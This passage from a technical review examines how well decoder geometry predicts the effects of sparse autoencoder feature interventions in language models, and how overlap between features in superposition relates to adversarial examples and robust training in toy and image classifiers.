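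Some of the jumps reflect the SAE more than the language model. To check this, Li put the predicted layer-4 values back into Pythia and tried to predict how each ablation changed the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject, measured as the difference between two logits (the scores that the final softmax turns into probabilities). The more accurate SAE values gave a mean error of 0.285, which was worse than the standard prediction (0.146) and worse than predicting no change (0.237). The entries that cross the cutoff add up to a larger change than the activation undergoes, and a change in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct cancels the excess. Counting the SAE features that change can therefore overestimate how much the model changes.

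Li used derivatives through the actual layer, so this accuracy does not carry over to substitutes that require less computation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined one such substitute, regression coefficients. For the directions with the largest coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the measured steering effect, and its sign was wrong for 21–50% of pairs, depending on the setting.

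### Crowded features and side effects

Another substitute is quick to compute because it needs only the SAE's decoder. If a feature's write direction has many close neighbours, adding it should also raise their readouts. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) approximates this rise as αc, where α is the steering strength and c is the neighbour's cosine similarity to the steered feature. It claims that features in crowded regions need less steering strength to push a model past the threshold for a behaviour such as refusing a request. But if crowding spreads the effect of steering over many features, it should also cause more side effects.

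Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested this on 300 SAE features in each of four models. The test used short passages from Wikipedia, including some that strongly activated the feature and some that did not activate it. For each passage, Duan added the feature's decoder direction to the activation of the last token, with α = 1, and measured two things:

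- Stability is the average cosine between the change in the logits on each passage and the mean change over all passages. It is 1 if steering always pushes the output in the same direction.
- Collateral change is the number of features in a later layer whose values change by more than 0.05, out of a fixed panel of frequently active features. A second SAE, between one and four layers later, supplies these values.

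Decoder crowding is the average absolute cosine between a feature's decoder direction and those of its nearest neighbours. In GPT-2 small, crowding had a rank correlation of 0.47 with collateral change, the highest of any single predictor. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the features in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Crowding therefore helps predict side effects in this model, but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

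The result did not generalise well. Duan also fitted regressions to groups of predictors and tested them on features left out of the fitting. The rank correlations between predicted and measured collateral change were as follows:

| Model | Geometry only | All predictors except activation strength |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.33 | 0.38 |
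| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Geometry barely predicted collateral change in Pythia-70M, even though its SAE was among the more crowded ones. Crowded features in Pythia did have less stable effects, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between crowding and stability. In both Pythia and Llama, the best single predictor of collateral change was the size of a feature's direct effect on the logits, calculated by multiplying its decoder direction by the model's output weights.

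The first column also reflects more than overlap, because the geometric predictors include the lengths of the encoder and decoder directions and the alignment between them. With α = 1 for every feature, a longer decoder direction makes the intervention stronger. In Llama, decoder length had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the intervention, so part of the 0.54 may arise because stronger interventions change more features.

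Duan tested whether the predictions are useful by comparing features predicted to steer cleanly with features predicted not to. When Duan chose features by geometry alone in GPT-2 small, those predicted to steer cleanly had a stability of 0.61, against 0.54 for the others, and caused 13% less collateral change relative to the size of their effect on the logits. The difference in collateral change was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons, and it weakened when Duan doubled the steering strength. In Llama, the features predicted to steer cleanly by the full set of predictors caused about a quarter less collateral change but were not clearly more stable.

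Crowding is a property of one feature, so these correlations don't show that the features that change are the ones that overlap with the steered feature. Steering a crowded feature could have widespread effects through neurons that take it as input, while its nearest neighbours stay the same. An SAE can also create the correlation by splitting one property into several entries. Each entry then looks crowded, and steering along it may change several later features that represent the same property. Duan uses the first-order formula only to motivate the choice of predictors and doesn't test it on individual pairs of features.

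### Cosines and effects between pairs

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, came closer to a pairwise test. They trained three SAEs around one layer of Pythia-160M, one on the residual stream before the layer, one on what the layer's MLP block added, and one on the stream after the layer. They looked for triples in which a state feature from the first SAE and an update feature from the second jointly predict a target feature in the third. They ranked a triple highly if the target was more active when both other features were present than their separate associations with it would suggest. After filtering, 262,735 candidate triples remained.

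To test a triple, Droste and colleagues found tokens where the state and update features were both active. They subtracted the update feature's contribution from the MLP output, encoded the resulting stream again and measured the average change in the target. They called an effect strong if it was at least two standard deviations of the target's value, and 38,125 triples met this threshold.

Suppose one tried to find these triples from the cosine between the decoder directions of the update and target features. Precision is the share of selected triples that have strong effects, and recall is the share of all strong triples that the rule selects:

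| Update–target cosine | Triples selected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 262,735 | 14.5% | 100% |
| At least 0.5 | 5,855 | 66.2% | 10.2% |
| At least 0.7 | 3,211 | 70.2% | 5.9% |

A strong effect is almost five times as likely when the cosine is high as it is among all candidates. But very few of the strong triples have a high cosine. Adding the cosine between the state and target features does not help much, because both cosines are below 0.7 in 88.0% of strong triples. Lowering the cutoff to 0.4 still misses 62.1% of them. These percentages describe candidates that already showed a statistical interaction, so they may not hold for pairs of features chosen at random. The triples are also not independent observations, because the same update and target features can appear in several triples with different state features.

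Droste and colleagues conclude that many strong effects depend on the combination of state and update features and cannot be found from pairwise cosines. The low recall does not show that overlap is unimportant, because no further layer operates between the ablation and the measurement. If the update feature has value f and write direction w, removing it changes the target's readout by exactly −f(r·w), where r is the target's encoder direction. The effect therefore comes from read–write overlap and the SAE's selection rule. The decoder cosine is an imperfect proxy for this overlap and contains no information about the selection rule.

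Under the selection rule, small overlaps can add up to change whether a target is active. Suppose a target becomes active only when its readout exceeds 1, and the state and update features each have a value of 2 and an overlap of 0.3 with the target's read direction. Each feature adds 0.6 to the readout, so together they activate the target, and removing either one turns it off. If the target's read and write directions coincided, both overlaps would fall below even the 0.4 cutoff. The SAEs in this experiment keep a fixed number of the largest values, so a target can also become active or inactive because the readouts of competing entries have changed, as Li's results suggest.

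The unit of measurement probably contributes as well. A feature that has the value 5 on one token in 10,000 and is otherwise zero has a standard deviation of 0.05 over all tokens. An average change of 0.1, or 2% of its value when active, would count as strong. Measuring effects in standard deviations prevents features with large values from dominating the results, but it makes the criterion easier to meet for rare features.

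The evidence from a second model, Gemma 3 4B, is more favourable to cosines. Droste and colleagues tested the 30,000 highest-ranked of its 231,198 candidate triples and found 12,139 with strong effects. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of these, and both were below 0.4 in only 18.9%. The 30,000 triples with the highest update–target cosines included 68.2% of the 12,139. They didn't test the other candidates, so we don't know what share of all strong triples in Gemma could be found by cosine.

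### Near-perfect cosines with no ablation effect

A high cosine does not guarantee a strong effect either, since 30% of the high-cosine triples had none. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) found an extreme case in a toy network of the kind Elhage and colleagues used. The network compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained an SAE on the network's activations and matched each of the 22 features to the SAE entry with the closest decoder direction, ignoring the sign of the cosine. Researchers often use such a match as evidence that an SAE has found a feature.

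Two of the 22 features matched SAE entries with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998 in magnitude, but those entries never became active when the features were present alone, so ablating the entries had no effect. Each of the two features pointed in the opposite direction to another feature, and the SAE had learned a single entry for each pair. Because the SAE's encoder passes only positive values, that entry responded only to the other feature in the pair.

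Steering gave the opposite result. When Bal set the two entries to negative values, the outputs for the previously silent features rose 310 and 203 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. The first-order formula accounts for both results because ablation multiplies the direction by the entry's natural value, which is zero here, while steering multiplies it by a value the researcher chooses. Whether overlap has an effect can therefore depend on the intervention, even for the same entry and target.

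Bal's abstract misleadingly reports that up to 77% of the features that pass the standard cosine test are inert in this way. That figure comes from 17 of 22 matches in a deliberately poor SAE, and only one of those 17 had a cosine above the paper's cutoff of 0.90. In a later run, three of the 18 matches above the cutoff were inert. Bal also tried the test on a published SAE for GPT-2 small with 83 concepts. Only seven had a match with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those was inert, so the rate in real models is still unknown.

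### The same feature in different contexts

When a feature does have an effect, the effect can differ between inputs. Removing feature i always subtracts a multiple of the same vector wᵢ, but the change in the logits is approximately

−fᵢUJ(h)wᵢ,

where U is the model's output matrix and J(h) is the matrix of derivatives from the current layer to the input of U. The matrix J(h) depends on the rest of the activations and on the other tokens in the text, so the same change can push the output in a different direction in each context.

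In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed SAE features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each in up to 64 contexts, and measured how the resulting changes in the logits varied. One group of features was associated with a fact, which country a city is in. Another was consistently active in tasks such as copying an earlier word from the prompt, applying a rule stated in the prompt or translating a word.

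Only 25 of the 10,632 factual features with enough data, counted across three SAEs, pushed the logits in one consistent direction. About 19% of the factual features had effects that varied within a small number of dimensions. Among the features for copying and similar tasks, three of 239 had a consistent direction. These counts do not show that all the remaining effects are disordered, because they depend on the cutoffs for each category and the method could not assign any pattern to well over half of the features.

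Duan's measurements agree for the larger models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The groups of features selected by predicted cleanliness had an average stability of only about 0.2 in these models, compared with 0.8 to 0.9 in Pythia-70M. In models like the larger two, a single number computed from two write directions could at best predict an average effect.

A feature needs some of this variation to do its job. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word must raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and of "car" in another. Hoang and colleagues make this point about copying and translation features, so an inconsistent effect is not a sign of crosstalk.

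### Predicting effects from the model's weights

If overlap with what later components read is the useful quantity, the weights of those components should give a better predictor than the write directions of other features. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tried this in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They took the dot product between a feature's write direction and the output weights for every token in the vocabulary, after applying the model's final normalisation. For one feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, the highest-scoring tokens included "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice", so removing this feature should make such words less likely.

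Liu and Deng tested the method on features whose top ten tokens formed a coherent group. They ablated 100 of these features per layer, each on the text that activated it most strongly, and measured the change in the logit of its top token. For comparison, they ablated another feature that was active at the same position and had a write direction of similar length, but no coherent group of tokens. The coherent feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, with median changes of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other feature.

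Liu and Deng made a similar prediction for attention. An attention head compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from others to decide which tokens to read from. They multiplied each feature's write direction by the head's query and key weights to identify features that should strongly influence where the next layer attends. Ablation confirmed this prediction too. By the median in each test, ablating features identified through the query weights changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as ablating comparison features, and ablating those identified through the key weights changed it at least nine times as much.

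These results are much clearer than those for decoder cosines, but the tests were also easier. Liu and Deng compared features with unusually strong predicted effects against features without them, in the contexts where the first group was most active. This shows that the weights can identify strong effects, but not how accurately they predict the size of an ordinary one. The method also covers only direct paths to the next attention layer or to the output. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features had a coherent group of output tokens, compared with more than half in the final layer. A feature in an early layer acts mainly through later layers, so predicting its effect requires derivatives through those layers or an actual intervention.

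### Telling crosstalk from intended computation

Even if we could predict a feature's effects exactly, we would not know which effects are errors. Suppose steering along "legal document" raises both "formal tone" and "French" in a later layer. The first change may be a sensible inference and the second a false signal, but Duan's measure counts both as collateral change. Droste and colleagues treat similar changes between features as steps in the model's computation. The two studies describe much the same kind of measurement in different words, and neither checks whether the changes help or harm the output.

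The cosine between two features' write directions isn't enough to determine whether the features interfere. A neuron may produce a false signal through a path on which the two write directions are perpendicular. Two directions may also overlap because one feature is useful evidence for the other, as "December" was for "Christmas" in the bag-of-words network.

One way to isolate the contribution of overlap is to change the reader and leave the feature alone. If wᵢ has length one, replacing a read direction rⱼ with

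rⱼ − (rⱼ·wᵢ)wᵢ

removes everything that the reader receives directly from feature i. If the output then improves on texts that contain feature i but not feature j, the overlap was causing harmful crosstalk on those texts. If it gets worse, the overlap was useful, whether or not an uncompressed network would have needed it. This resembles the test by Olah and colleagues in which they set one virtual weight to zero and measured the loss. The edit has little effect on other features with small overlaps. With rⱼ·wᵢ = 0.2, a feature whose write direction has a cosine of 0.03 with wᵢ contributes only 0.006 less per unit. However, it has to change a component that the language model uses. Changing the encoder of an SAE would alter only the researcher's measurement, and a model's own neurons often read many features at once.

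Performance on a task gives coarser evidence that an effect is useful. Hoang and colleagues tested the model on a task in which each prompt assigned labels to groups of words and the model had to name the label for a new list. In one SAE, they found nine features that were active on nearly all of these prompts. Removing all nine reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on prompts that the model had originally answered correctly. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. The first nine features contribute to the task, so their large effects should not be treated as interference. But the drop in accuracy measures only the net effect of the whole group, and some individual effects could still be harmful crosstalk that the useful ones outweigh.

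## Adversarial inputs that add up small overlaps

Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network give the wrong answer. They are a stricter test of whether a network suppresses crosstalk than ordinary inputs. On ordinary inputs, the crosstalk terms in a readout have mixed signs and partly cancel, but an attacker can choose a change that gives them all the same sign.

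Suppose a readout has overlaps of magnitude 0.03 with 100 other features, each with a value of 0.2. Each feature then contributes ±0.006 to the readout. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.06 in magnitude (0.006 × √100), which a threshold of 0.5 easily removes. If the signs all agree, the total is 0.6 in magnitude, and a false signal can pass the threshold. With random signs, 0.6 would be ten standard deviations from zero, so ordinary inputs would almost never produce it.

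### What the attacker gains

An attacker also has to keep the change small. Changing 100 features by 0.2 each is a change of length 2, whereas raising the target feature itself by 0.6 is a change of length 0.6. Moving the readout through small overlaps therefore takes a larger change than raising the target feature directly, unless there are many more than 100 overlaps to use.

With tied readers of length one, the most effective change of a given length alters every feature in proportion to its overlap with the target. It moves the readout by its length times the square root of the sum of the target's squared overlaps, including its overlap of 1 with itself. If the directions are spread evenly, that sum is n/d. For 20,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the square root is √20, or about 4.5, so a change of length 0.11 moves the readout by about 0.5. About 95% of that movement is crosstalk, although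 a typical feature changes by less than 0.001. Ten ordinary active features, each with a value of 1, have a combined length of 3.2 but typically produce crosstalk of only 0.1.

This calculation assumes the attacker can set every feature freely. If absent features cannot take negative values, the attacker can use only those with positive overlaps, and the change must have a length of about 0.15. A real attacker changes pixels or words, so the earlier layers determine which combinations of features the attacker can produce. Those layers can also help the attacker. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that false features created in one layer can serve as inputs to an attack on the next.

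### Vulnerability in the copying model

Elhage and colleagues tested this in 2022 on their ReLU copying model, using attacks whose length was 10% of the average input's. An automatic search for attacks failed when features were very sparse, because most ReLUs output zero and gave it no gradient to follow. They instead calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The formula above may explain this, since the squared movement of the attacked readout grows in proportion to n/d. But they hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, because there were already convincing explanations that did not involve it.

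Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with a gradient attack, adding a little noise to get around inactive ReLUs, which pass no gradient. They trained 30 networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions and varied how often features were present. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. They don't explain the dip, but one possible reason is that a feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other feature, so an attacker doesn't have many small overlaps to add up.

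They describe this as evidence that superposition controls robustness. However, they varied the sparsity of the data, which changes the inputs under attack as well as the network. They argue that the change in inputs should make networks trained on sparser data look more robust, and so hide part of the effect.

### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a toy classifier for which the correct answer is always known. Its inputs come in groups of equal size, one for each class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The network compresses the inputs into fewer dimensions than there are classes and computes a score for each class from the result. After an attack, the researchers can add up the groups again to find the correct answer, and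 they count the attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one.

Let wᵢ be the write direction of input i, and let r_a and r_b be the read directions of the current class and the class the attacker wants. Changing each input by δᵢ raises the score of b relative to that of a by

Σᵢ δᵢ wᵢ·(r_b − r_a).

For a change of fixed length, this sum is largest when each δᵢ is proportional to wᵢ·(r_b − r_a). The best attack therefore also changes inputs that belong to other classes if their directions overlap more with one of the two classes than with the other.

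For example, suppose classes a and b have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a third class has direction (0.71, 0.71), it overlaps equally with both, and the attack doesn't change its inputs. If its direction is (0.71, −0.71), the dot product is −1.41, and the attack strongly reduces its inputs. The squared overlaps are the same in both arrangements, so the total overlap doesn't determine the attack.

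The networks that Stevinson and colleagues attacked are linear up to their class scores, so the predicted change is just the gradient of the difference between two scores. Attacks that follow the gradient should therefore match the prediction closely, and they did, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about zero for random changes. Two attacks that don't use the gradient are a better test, and in the largest network, with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, they had cosines of 0.79 and 0.55 with the prediction.

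Experiments that varied the amount of superposition provide better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any attack size tested. In two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. In five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% with five classes to 33.5% with twenty. When the researchers kept one class perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the other classes left its inputs unchanged. In this setting, superposition is enough to create adversarial examples.

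### Why one attack can fool several networks

Attacks designed for one network often fool another trained separately. If the best attack depends only on overlaps between features, attacks should transfer whenever two networks arrange their features in the same way. This holds even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other, since rotation leaves every dot product unchanged.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this by training networks from different random starts on three kinds of data. In the first, inputs were active independently. In the second, each class shared its active inputs with a partner class. In the third, the classes formed a cycle, and neighbouring classes were often active together. To compare two networks, they calculated the cosine between every pair of classes in each network, then correlated the two sets of cosines. The similarities below cover three sizes of network,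 from six classes in two dimensions to 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The transfer rates are for seven classes in two dimensions.

| Correlation in the data | Similarity between networks | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17–0.18 | 5% |
| Pairs of classes | 0.25–0.47 | 33% |
| Cycle of classes | 0.80–0.92 | 98% |

Without correlations, each network can separate the classes in its own way, so an attack that adds up overlaps in one network mostly cancels out in another. Strong correlations limit how a network can arrange its features, so even networks that have never shared weights end up with the same weak points. Networks trained on similar data could therefore be open to the same attacks, even if different groups built them.

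Shared arrangements are less certain in image classifiers. Networks trained from scratch on the same small photographs arranged their classes similarly from run to run, for example with "cat" close to "dog". But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a network that already classified images very well, the classes were about equally far apart, and their order differed between runs. Shared overlaps between classes could not explain the transfer of adversarial inputs between networks like these.

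### Attacks on image classifiers

To control superposition in a larger model, the same researchers added a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer, which reads an image as a series of patches. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score, as expected from the overlaps between the class directions.

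They measured the agreement by correlating the predicted and estimated effects on the eight classes that were neither the original nor the target. The last column gives accuracy after an attack that changes each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range:

| Dimensions for ten classes | Correlation with predicted effects | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
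| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues use the last column to argue that vulnerability is not just a result of reduced capacity. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images fell from 77.2% to 50.2% as the layer narrowed, while accuracy under attack stayed low throughout.

But the same column is evidence that overlap in this layer is not the cause of the vulnerability. From the widest layer to the narrowest, the average absolute cosine between classes rose from about 0.12 to 0.61, but accuracy under attack barely changed. The narrowest network kept 20% of its ordinary accuracy, compared with 15% for the widest. Overlap in this layer predicts which other classes an attack disturbs, but not whether the attack succeeds. Overlap in earlier layers may still contribute, since the experiment did not measure or control it.

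The pattern also appeared without a narrow layer when the researchers increased weight decay. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation with the predicted effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They concluded that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, and that attacks exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change.

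### Whether robust training works by reducing overlap

If overlap makes networks vulnerable, making them robust should reduce overlap. The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data along with their correct answers. Elhage and colleagues tried this briefly and found that it reduced superposition, but the attacks had to reach 80% of the input's length to eliminate superposition entirely.

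Gorton and Lewis trained copying models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these robust networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable to attack than ordinary networks. In the pair they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about half as large in the robust network. Robust networks were also often less vulnerable than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of features probably matters as well as their number.

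To test a real model, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, an image network, that other researchers had trained against attacks of different sizes. SAEs with the same number of active entries reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for it. Another possible explanation is that a robust network ignores fine detail in the image, which could make its activations easier to reconstruct whatever the angles between its features.

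They also found that a strong attack nearly tripled the number of active SAE features in the last group of layers, from 126 to 351. Aligned crosstalk would produce such an increase, but an SAE may also respond erratically to inputs unlike its training data.

Robustness and low superposition could also have a common cause. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the correct answer but are easy to disturb. On this view, robust training teaches a network to ignore these patterns, which leaves it with fewer features to store and less need for superposition. The network becomes more robust because it has dropped the fragile features, rather than because the remaining ones overlap less.

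Their evidence includes an experiment in which they altered images to fool a network and labelled each one with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained on these images still classified ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes. Gorton and Lewis reply that an attack through superposition would also contain such information, because it activates combinations of useful features that interfere with the target.

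Data alone cannot explain every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed some that come from quirks of the classifier and don't reflect patterns in the data. The toy classifier of Stevinson and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because every input to it is real evidence for its class and the attacks disappear when the network has enough dimensions.

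*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* supports the common-cause explanation with an experiment on copying models. The models had 30 strong features, with values up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training made the models drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity, including two at which ordinary models kept all 100.

The result is so clean partly because of how the experiment defines non-robust features. Attacks could be up to 10% as long as the average input, a limit of roughly 1 or more with these values. An attack could therefore change a weak feature by about five times its largest possible value, so the network had little to gain from storing it. This would make weak features worth dropping even if they didn't overlap with any others. The experiment shows one way robust training can reduce superposition, but not that the reduction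 makes the network robust.

Robust training does not always reduce the number of features, either. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated how many features networks use from the activations of an SAE. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation, their effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

F equals 100 if 100 features have equal shares, and less if a few of them dominate. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition.

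Adversarial training increased F on image tasks with two classes, in some cases doubling it, but reduced F by up to 60% on tasks with ten classes. In networks with a single hidden layer, it reduced F for layers of 8 to 32 neurons and increased F for layers of 128 or more. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features for defence, while one without it has to drop some. The fall in superposition that Gorton and Lewis infer for ResNet18 fits the pattern for number of classes, because its task, ImageNet, has a thousand.

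These results contradict the prediction that robustness always requires fewer features. They are weaker evidence about overlap, because F depends on how evenly activation is spread over the SAE's entries, not on the angles between those entries. A network with unused dimensions could add features without increasing overlap.

### Suppressing small activations on ordinary images

If small crosstalk terms are only a liability, suppressing them should do little harm to a network's performance. Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, using ordinary images without any attacks. They used SoLU, which multiplies each activation by its softmax. Activations of 4, 1 and 1 become about 3.6, 0.05 and 0.05, so the largest goes from 4 times the size of each of the others to about 80 times. A normalisation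 step then rescales the result.

They inserted SoLU into each block of several small image networks with the same overall design and compared accuracy with and without it. Accuracy fell by nearly 50% in networks built from MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3 blocks, but by only about 1% with ConvNeXt blocks. With MobileNeXt blocks, it fell by 42% when the network used batch normalisation, which normalises activations using statistics from many images, and by 4% with layer normalisation, which uses only the current image.

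Normalisation was only part of the explanation. MobileNet blocks still lost 17% with layer normalisation, while ConvNeXt blocks lost only 6% on average with batch normalisation and ReLUs. Hollard and colleagues conclude that some designs rely on interference and others hardly use it. The interference they rely on could be constructive crosstalk, like that in the bag-of-words network.

However, SoLU suppresses small activations whether they are crosstalk or weak but real features. A large loss of accuracy therefore shows that the small activations mattered, but not that they came from overlap. Overlap is a doubtful explanation for MobileNetV3, which was among the networks that lost the most accuracy, because the researchers found that its feature maps were mostly close to perpendicular before they added SoLU.
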